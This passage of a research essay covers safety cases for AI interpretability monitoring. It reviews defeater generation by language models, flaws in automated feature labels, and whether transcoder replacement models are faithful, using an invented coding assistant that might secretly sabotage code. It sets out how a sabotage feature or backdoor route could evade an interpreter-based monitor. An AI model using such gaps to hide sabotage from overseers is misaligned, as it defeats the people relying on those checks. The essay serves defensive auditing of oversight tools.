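Checklists are broader but less detailed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks, and includes a checklist of 19 questions about fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive bias. Some would be useful in the invented case. For example, one question is whether any part of the case relies on the conclusion it is meant to support. Answering it would reveal the circularity if a company trusted its interpreter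 because a second copy of it had approved the labels. Other questions are too easy to answer, because a team can truthfully say that it has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable" without finding any defeaters.

Guide words come from hazard analysis. Engineers who study a chemical plant combine each flow with words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", then ask what each deviation would cause. Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods of searching for defeaters to another document, and published trials of guide words on safety arguments are hard to find. Guide words are easy to try on the interpreter's work, though. Applied to its labels, "no" points to features that the interpreter skipped because its sample contained no passage that activates them, and "late" points to labels that it wrote before the company last fine-tuned the assistant.

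"More" leads to a defeater that isn't in the table. The assistant's reasoning about sabotage might involve more features than anyone expects, each with an accurate and harmless label such as "deadline pressure" or "code that few people read". W1 would then be false, and better labelling wouldn't help because every label would already be right.

Listing defeaters can duplicate ordinary safety analysis. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that published examples of defeaters are sometimes just causes of failure, such as a power cut, which that analysis should find anyway. They ask whether listing defeaters adds to the analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. The objection is weaker for a step that an AI performs. A hazard analysis of the coding assistant would cover what the assistant might do to the company's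 code, but would not normally cover whether the label scores came from new passages.

Outside challengers also help to counter bias. Barrett and colleagues assume that developers who write a safety case for their own system will be biased towards showing that it is safe. They compare these developers to defence lawyers and want someone to act as the prosecution. In their approach, the team first criticises its own case, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Colleagues who didn't work on the case then challenge it, followed by third parties, and the team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite the example of an external review of a missile defence system that found the system could launch by accident.

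Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) held two workshops with people from the UK's Ministry of Defence and experts from the United States and Germany to find defeaters for their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. They also suggest developing a full counter-case to try to refute the claim, which would require challengers to do more than criticize individual steps.

Barrett and colleagues hope that the opposing biases will cancel out, or at least correct each other. This works better in court, where both sides can usually examine the evidence. An outside challenger who sees only the company's written case could raise D4 or D11. But D2 and D7 depend on which passages and which version the company used, so a challenger would need the company's records to settle them.

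### Language models as a source

The first tests of language models as a source of defeaters were modest. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Eight were about how the elements of an argument connect, seven were about what the elements mean, and seven asked for examples, such as a claim and a defeater for it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average rating was 1.40.

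This is mostly a test of whether the model knew the notation, despite the paper's title. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues left the search for defeaters in existing safety cases to later work. Graydon and Lehman are unimpressed by such tests because the answers are in manuals freely available online.

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, ran a more relevant test with the older GPT-3.5. They gave it claims one at a time from two safety cases, without examples or background, and compared its defeaters with those written by people. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and missed fewer than 15%. For the drone, it also suggested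 five reasonable defeaters that people had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference, such as bird attacks.

Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in studies like this came from papers older than the models' training cut-offs, so a model might have been reproducing its training data. This would explain some matches with the published collider case. It is less likely to explain matches with the drone case, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written it.

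The most useful evidence on practical value comes from Viger, who reported in 2025 on 171 generated defeaters and a study in which eight practitioners used a model while developing safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. Only about 5% of the defeaters were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. People and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed.

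It is less clear how to tell a good defeater from a bad one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined the scores that two reviewers had given Viger's defeaters. The reviewers had judged separately how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where the problem was and why it mattered. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. On the "why" part of the defeaters for a car's cruise control, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

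Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier to do the scoring, and report an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84. But they train it on defeaters that the reviewers agreed on, which are the clearer cases. The classifier may make scoring more consistent, but it can't resolve the experts' disagreements. Gohar and Lutz's reviewers agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.81, probably because they only had to judge whether two defeaters meant the same thing.

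Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and safety cases, and concluded that nobody had yet shown the models were effective. They want the models compared with people who have a good checklist, which would be much cheaper than comparing them with new experts for every case. GPT-3.5 is many generations old, so its miss rate is a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

### When an AI lists the doubts about an AI's work

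Viger argues that generating defeaters is a fairly safe use of language models, because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of the defeaters the model lists, but if it omits one, the team may wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to worry about. There is more reason to expect the model's omissions to coincide with the system's faults when the system is an AI interpreter than when it is a cruise control, because a model from the same family may share the interpreter's blind spots.

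Barrett and colleagues provide a small example of how hard this would be to notice. They asked 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probability of each of eight defeaters. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, received 19%. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points over ten repetitions, which Barrett and colleagues consider a strength of the method. The low figure may well be right, and nothing suggests that the model was protecting other models. But if it did underestimate this risk, all 50 instances would make the same error, and repeating the exercise wouldn't reveal it.

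Gohar and Lutz found that GPT-3.5 tended to miss defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider assumed that a certain 10 MHz signal was the right one to monitor, and the model didn't question this, although people did. In a case that relies on an interpreter, W1 to W4 are often the unstated assumptions. Writing them out as claims therefore probably helps a language model as much as a human reviewer, because the model can then look for defeaters of each one.

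A company can also arrange the work to reduce the risk. People should write their own list before they see the model's; Viger's practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after a first pass. The model should come from a different developer than the interpreter. The company can test the model by planting a flaw in a copy of the safety case, such as label scores from the wrong passages, and checking whether the model finds it. People would still have to judge the results. Graydon and Lehman warn that supervising a machine's list is a different task from thinking of the doubts oneself, and that we don't know how well people supervise.

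### When to stop

Any list of defeaters might be incomplete. "Not all defeaters were identified" is itself an undercutting defeater, because the claim could still be in doubt even if every listed defeater were false. The keypad map has a defeater of this kind at the top, about unidentified design errors. Bloomfield and colleagues attach a similar defeater to the side-claim of a decomposition, namely that the decomposition overlooks some cases.

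Sometimes a team can eliminate such a defeater. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues test a program made up of four blocks of code, and one defeater is that the tester hasn't identified all the blocks. Software can eliminate this defeater by listing the blocks. The invented company can likewise count its features and check that all million have labels. But nobody can list every reason for doubt. If the company argues that its list is complete because three teams found nothing new, it relies on the rule that three teams would have found anything important, and this rule has defeaters of its own. The company therefore has to leave the completeness defeater as a residual doubt. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and say that, as with hazards, the best anyone can do is identify as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable.

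This isn't a special weakness of eliminative argumentation. A conventional safety case can also overlook something, and is less likely to mention it.

A team still needs a rule for when to stop listing defeaters, and one option is to stop at an inference that can't fail. In the 2012 example, the report defines an egregious error as one that makes every run of the affected code fail, so a block that has run successfully contains no such error. Likewise, in the invented case, the useful claim follows from the measured claim if W1 to W4 are true. But this only moves the doubts into the side-claims, whose evidence will never be conclusive.

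For everything else, Goodenough and colleagues propose stopping when no further doubts are credible. This works for keypads, which most people understand. It works less well for AI interpreters, because people who know little about interpretability will run out of credible doubts sooner than experts will. A team could therefore satisfy the rule by choosing inexperienced reviewers. Even a careful team could stop too soon. The table looked reasonably complete with twelve entries until the guide word "more" produced another.

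Comparing two independent searches gives a less subjective test. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search finds $n_1$ defeaters, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}.$$

In Viger's user study, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%. If these are shares of one combined list, both found the other 47%. For every 100 defeaters on the list, people found 70 and the model 77, so the estimated total is $70 \times 77 / 47 \approx 115$, and both would have missed about 15.

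The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every defeater is equally easy to find, but people and models are both likely to notice the obvious ones. Using two models from the same family would make the estimate even more misleading, because their lists would overlap heavily and the estimated number of missing defeaters would be close to zero.

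A sensible rule for a step that an AI performs is to keep searching for defeaters until an outsider who has access to the records and uses a different method finds only more specific versions of doubts already on the list. The team should also note who searched, how and for how long, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the completeness defeater. By this rule, the invented company should keep searching, because using the guide words turned up a way W1 can fail even when the labels are accurate.

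## Testing doubts about feature labels

The invented company cites high label scores to support W1, the side-claim that its labels would reveal any sabotage feature. How strongly these scores support W1 depends on how the company calculates them, and researchers have found several kinds of bad label that score well.

### How a language model writes and scores labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that does the same for dictionary features. The pipeline first records when each feature is active across ten million tokens (words or word fragments) of text. It then shows a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens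 marked and their activation strengths listed, and the model writes a label. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features.

The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise and specific, but don't cover its weaker activity. Labels based on passages drawn evenly from every level of activation can be too broad to mean much.

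A feature may also have no passages to choose from. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, about 15% were never active in the ten million tokens. The share fell to 5% when the pipeline processed longer stretches of text, and to 1% with text closer to the dictionary's training data. Reasoning about sabotage is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the features for it could easily be among those without a usable label.

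Once the labels exist, a scorer model tests them. Four of the scores are especially relevant to W1:

| Score | What the scorer model does with the label | Faults that can leave the score high |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token. The score is the correlation with the recorded activity. | The label is too broad. |
| Detection | It decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. | The label describes the right passages but the wrong tokens, or it fits many other features equally well. |
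| Fuzzing | It decides whether someone has marked the right tokens in a passage. | The label describes the right tokens but leaves out the context they need. |
| Intervention | It judges whether changing the feature makes the model write text that fits the label better. | The label doesn't describe when the feature becomes active on its own, or it fits other features with the same effect. |

The first three scores measure how well a label predicts activity. Bills and colleagues themselves warned that such a test can't distinguish what a neuron does from something merely correlated with it (cited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A label that describes only a correlate may stop predicting activity when the data change.

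Intervention scoring is different because it changes the feature. With $z$ for the label and $p$ for the scorer model's probability, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text written with the feature changed})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues only compare interventions of equal strength. They describe a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. A feature that makes a coding assistant write vulnerable code could be similar, in which case a label based on the passages that activate it would be of little use.

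### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the GPT-4 labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and no other text. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron responded to them in sentences. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label.

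On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fit its label, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Labels with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

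The scoring method explains how bad labels got good scores. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". To expose the error, the scorer needs a passage that contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

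The percentages describe neurons in an old model, so they are a poor guide to a current labeller's error rate. The sampling problem remains for any labeller, because random passages rarely test the boundary of a label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* notes that labels for dictionary features also tend to be too broad, and tests them on sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing labels and writes prompts to decide between them. The paper reports that this improves on labels written in one attempt.

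Vague wording makes labels even harder to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" means ingredients, all Italian food or both. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free text with a structured language for labels. They report that the structured labels are similarly accurate and more consistent, which would help an interpreter that has to search a million labels for signs of sabotage.

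For the invented company, the best test would use pairs of transcripts in which the assistant deliberately weakens a login check in one and makes an honest change to the same code in the other. The company finds every feature that is more active in the sabotage transcript, then gives a scorer model each feature's label and asks which transcript activates the feature more. A label such as "edits to login code" fits both transcripts, so the scorer would be right only about half the time, showing that the label is too broad to reveal sabotage. If the scorer does well on many such pairs, with a separate result for each feature, the company can eliminate much of D1, D2 and D4 together. It must also look for places in the sabotage transcripts where a feature is strongly active but its label doesn't fit, which would mean the label is too narrow.

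### Features with several meanings

Each feature in a dictionary is supposed to have one meaning, but some features respond to several unrelated things, and some to no recognisable pattern. A labeller can still find something that most of the passages that activate such a feature have in common.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often automatic labelling fails in this and other ways. Three language models each labelled all 16,384 features in a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and each label received three automatic scores. Three interpretability researchers then separately reviewed the results with a visual tool. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest of the dictionary.

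By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had adequate labels, and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. These figures are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the judgements with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had assessed with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The hand-made judgements scored an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories, but the classifier's extensions scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

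When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed thresholds on the scores, 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set passed as well explained. The rate for a whole dictionary may be lower, because the tool was designed to send ambiguous features to the researchers. The result is still a good reason not to use a score threshold as the only check on a label.

Suppose 18 of a feature's 20 passages are about retrying failed requests, and the other two are about switching off an alarm. The label "retrying requests" would fit 90% of the passages but miss the two that matter. To prevent this, the labeller can first sort the passages into groups, then label each group separately. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model grade the consistency of a feature's passages from 1 to 5, and instructs it that similar topics alone don't make passages consistent. The company could eliminate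 the doubt for a feature by showing that the feature's labels together account for all its activity in the sabotage transcripts, including any that belongs to a minor group.

People who check the results should read the passages before the label. In Kim and colleagues' study, one researcher read the suggested descriptions first, looked for matches, and later had to reverse three judgements. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem.

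### Labels that fit only the strongest activity

A label can fit every passage that the labeller saw and still fail on the same idea in another form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so Karne could change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

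Karne selected features of the model Gemma 3 27B whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, so they evidently respond to meaning to some extent. In the deepest layer tested, these features failed to respond to 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about a political leader in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. In a manual check of some of the features that failed, the labels were largely accurate for the passages that activated those features most strongly, so a score based on those passages wouldn't have revealed the failures.

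The gap between English and Serbian is probably overestimated, because Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian. A more general feature may also have been active in their place. The misses affect a slightly different part of the company's argument than D3 does. If a sabotage feature has an accurate label but is inactive when the assistant reasons in Serbian, people will still mark it as suspicious, but the monitor will find nothing. This counts against W2 as much as W1.

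D3 concerns weak and moderate activity, where a feature with a harmless label might respond to something else. Kim and colleagues drew five passages from each of four activity levels, and the company could do the same with coding transcripts and score each level separately. It should also stage the same sabotage in several forms, such as plain English reasoning, code comments, terse notes and other languages. If the labels predict activity equally well at every level and in every form, D3 is false for the forms the company tried.

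### Concepts that lie in several features

Dictionaries often divide one concept among several features, which researchers call splitting. Sometimes this is useful, as when one feature responds to algebra and another to geometry. In absorption, a feature seems to stand for a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead.

Kim and colleagues found a pair of features in which one responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", and the other responded only to "state". Each label was reasonable on its own, and the researcher noticed the gap only by reading the two features side by side. The three researchers' final results contained between 18 and 57 features with this kind of arbitrary split. That is few out of 16,384, but the researchers found only 23% to 44% of the cases in the reference set.

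A "deception" feature that stays inactive on deceptive code comments would be a serious problem for the company. People would mark the feature as suspicious and be reassured when it was inactive, but the deceptive comments might instead activate a feature labelled "comments in Python files".

Many features can also share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. McCann expects machine-generated labels to be at least as repetitive, but tested none. Most of the common labels concern grammatical number, so this collection is probably more repetitive than a whole dictionary. Repetition does no harm if every feature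 with the shared label goes on the shortlist, but it is dangerous when a sabotage feature has the same true but bland label as a hundred harmless ones.

McCann proposes a discrimination score for this. For each feature, the scorer model uses the label to tell texts that activate only that feature from texts that activate only a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, however well it does on detection. To check for absorption, the company would take each suspicious feature, find the features with the most similar directions, and record which of these features activate on each of many examples of deception. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the dictionary method itself on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features, so researchers can measure how often a dictionary feature is active when the true feature is. General benchmarks are less dependable. Chanin's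 *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits a widely used set and finds that two of its measures shouldn't be used.

Splitting can help the company if the features are active together. Suppose that reasoning about sabotage activates three features at once, and that each has a 0.7 chance of a label that reveals it. One good label is then enough. If the labeller's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all three is

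$$0.3^3 = 0.027.$$

If one blind spot causes every miss, the chance of missing all three is 0.3, about eleven times the 0.027 for independent misses. The true chance may lie between these figures. If the three labels depend on a single blind spot with probability $c$, and are otherwise independent, the chance of missing all three is $0.3c + 0.027(1-c)$. Even when $c$ is 0.1, this is about 0.054, twice the independent figure.

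The company could estimate how often misses coincide by checking the labels for 200 concepts that each lie in three known features. It should find about five concepts with all three labels wrong if the misses are independent, and about 60 if they share a cause. Some of the concepts would have to come from staged sabotage, because a labeller that is bad at recognising deception might do well on everything else. A second labeller doesn't necessarily help. Karne found almost the same difference between the two Serbian scripts whether the labels came from Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite, and suspects that the features are at fault rather than either labeller.

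If one of the three features is instead active for sabotage of tests, another for sabotage of login code and the third for sabotage of backups, the company needs all three labels to be right. If misses are independent, the chance of this is $0.7^3 = 0.343$. W1 covers this case because it requires a revealing label for every feature that takes part.

### Plausible labels on features that do nothing

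If a feature labeled as related to sabotage doesn't affect the assistant's behavior, people may monitor it and overlook a feature that does contribute to sabotage but has a harmless label.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high label scores show that a dictionary has found something the model learned. They trained dictionaries on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. They labelled and scored 100 features from each dictionary. For the larger models, the random copies had learned nothing, yet their fuzzing scores were similar to those of the trained models. In a control, each token received a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

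The likely explanation is that many features in the random models were active on only one or a few particular tokens. A label such as "the word 'return'" can be accurate for such a feature. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, so Heap and colleagues' result doesn't show that labels for trained models are wrong. It does make D4, the doubt about high averages, more credible, since thousands of easy single-word features could raise the average score. The company should report the scores for abstract features, such as an intention to deceive, separately.

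Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they also need a baseline. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activity of selected neurons with their activity from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons selected at random. Neurons selected because their activity closely followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the concept could be found in the model, but selecting by label had picked the wrong neurons.

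*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with baselines that are partly random. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained dictionaries scored 0.90. For causal editing, in which researchers change the model's behaviour through its features, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. The company therefore can't treat successful editing as proof that its dictionary contains the right features.

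A label may also describe a thought when the feature responds only to a word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, propose to test features that seem to represent reasoning by inserting typical cue words into other text and by having a language model search for counterexamples. The same test would suit a feature labelled "hidden plan". If adding "secretly" to a cake recipe activates the feature, the label overstates what the feature detects.

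To test whether the marked features help cause sabotage, the company would switch them off during staged sabotage, as in Anthropic's sketch. For comparison, it would separately switch off an equal number of other features with similar strength. If sabotage stops only in the first case, the marked features contribute to it. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* develops a statistical version that tests features by removing them one at a time, and limits the share of features that researchers wrongly declare necessary.

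For W1, the opposite error matters more. If three features support the same plan, switching off any one of them may change nothing, so none would appear necessary. The company should therefore also switch off features in groups. In a separate test, it should switch off only the *unmarked* features that are more active during sabotage. If the sabotage stops, some of the features behind it had labels that didn't reveal their role, and D1 is true.

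### Checking the discarded labels by hand

The company could also have people compare labels with passages for a random sample of the 999,600 features that never reached the shortlist. Kim and colleagues' researchers took about 45 to 55 seconds to judge whether a feature's labels were adequate, so 300 features would take roughly four hours. Suppose that people check 300 and find no errors. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

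$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

As with the sample for D8, the bound is too weak to settle the doubt, because 1% of the discarded labels is still about 10,000. The bound also assumes that people notice every wrong label. If they notice only 70%, the bound rises to about 1.4%, or 14,000 labels.

Enlarging the sample raises the chance of finding a wrong label only slowly. If exactly one label is wrong, people would have to check 95% of the features for a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as checking the whole dictionary.

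Most of those 10,000 mistakes would have no bearing on sabotage, so it makes more sense to check the features that could matter. The company can find these features without relying on their labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) starts with a dataset of texts that already have category labels and measures how well each feature's activity alone predicts each category. If the categories were staged sabotage and honest work, the company might find 2,000 discarded features that are more active during sabotage. People could check all of them in about 33 hours, so this group wouldn't need a statistical bound. They would still miss any feature that is active only in kinds of sabotage that the company didn't think to stage.

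## Testing doubts about replacement models

W2 says that the assistant doesn't reason about sabotage in a way that no feature captures. If it does, accurate labels don't help. The company's evidence for W2 is that its replacement model usually predicts the same next word as the assistant, but this compares only their outputs and W2 is about the computation that produces them.

### How researchers build a replacement model

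A replacement model usually keeps the original model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. It replaces the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) with substitutes called transcoders.

A transcoder is a learned dictionary that approximates an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. It therefore replaces a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

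Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ is the list of feature activities at layer $k$, the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k},$$

where the matrices $W^{k \to \ell}$ are learned. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true output $y^{\ell}$, plus a penalty for having many active features. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

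When the replacement model runs on its own, each layer passes its errors to the next. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, which supplies whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position takes from every other) at their values in the original model. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would produce it even if the features were useless.

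### How to read an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its next word. It has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. Adding up the arrows into a feature gives its total input.

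Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Following the graph's arrows backwards from "Austin" leads to features for saying "Austin", then to features for Texas and for naming a capital, and from Texas to Dallas. Another arrow runs straight from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

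The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, and the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in. If a path leads back to one, the explanation stops there.

### What the measures of fit show

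Four measures describe how well a replacement model fits. The published values come from Ameisen and colleagues, and the two scores are for a single example prompt.

| Measure | Definition | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The size of the error in the MLP outputs, relative to the outputs themselves | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Output agreement | How often the replacement model, without error terms, has the same most likely next token as the original | 50% for the 18-layer model |
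| Completeness score | The share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt words and not from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | The share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to prompt words and not to error terms | 0.61 |

A low reconstruction error shows that the features reproduce most of the activity, but the missing part may matter more than its size suggests. In an experiment in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), researchers removed one term from the training objective. The reconstruction error stayed low, but the model's predictions changed much more when they replaced only some of its layers.

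Output agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so their 50% agreement is for fairly hard cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a different set of prompts.

Agreement also needs a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters* concerns a model that had received extra training in reasoning. The version without that training already chose the same next token about 61% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. So a replacement model could reach 61% agreement while missing everything the extra training had changed. Similarly, if 10 of 400 tokens determine whether the assistant weakens a login check, a replacement model could get all 10 wrong and still agree on 97.5% of tokens. The company should therefore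 report agreement on the tokens that determine the outcome in staged sabotage.

The completeness score gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score requires whole paths without error terms. On the example prompt, a set of ordinary single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score as the cross-layer transcoder (0.78 against 0.80) but a much lower replacement score (0.37 against 0.61). The likely reason is that its paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If error terms supply about a fifth of the input at every step, the share that traces back to the prompt is roughly

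$$0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60.$$

The close match with the published scores is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. But the calculation shows why a high completeness score only weakly supports a claim about a long chain of reasoning.

### The right answer by a different route

A replacement model can match every output and still compute it differently. For an invented example, suppose that a small part of the assistant receives three inputs, each normally 0 or 1: the file handles logins ($a$), nobody will review the change ($b$) and the user has asked for an edit ($c$). One MLP works out whether there is an opportunity to add a backdoor unnoticed ($h$), and a later MLP decides whether to write it ($y$):

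$$h = \max(0,\; a + b - 1), \qquad y = \max(0,\; h + c - 1).$$

The assistant writes the backdoor only if all three inputs are 1. A cross-layer transcoder can get the same result with one early feature that contributes directly to the later MLP's output:

$$\hat{y} = \max(0,\; a + b + c - 2).$$

The two agree on all eight combinations of inputs. The transcoder still has a feature for $h$, because it must reproduce the output of the first MLP, but this feature has no effect on $\hat{y}$. In a graph for the backdoor, the "opportunity" feature would have no path to the output, and a reader would conclude that the assistant responds to three facts without assessing the opportunity.

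Two tests reveal the difference. In the first, researchers set $h$ to 0 in the assistant while all three inputs are 1, and $y$ drops from 1 to 0, which they would have no reason to expect from the graph. The second uses an unusually insistent request that raises $c$ to 2 while $a$ and $b$ are both 0. The assistant writes the backdoor, since $y = 1$, but $\hat{y}$ and the feature for $h$ are both 0. All the relevant computation is in the error term, no feature for it is active, and W2 is false.

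*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a toy model with known logic, where the transcoder turned multi-step chains into sums of single steps. Something similar may happen in real models. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues' single-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. Their cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which hid the interaction.

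*How far can observation take us* calls agreement on every input in a given domain "observational faithfulness". The company's evidence for W2 is of this kind, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses the same kind of evidence. It finds no "extractive" circuits in its smallest model, and argues that the 98.7% agreement rules out a poor replacement model as the explanation. High agreement makes that explanation less likely, but in the backdoor example the graph omits the real route even though agreement on ordinary inputs is 100%.

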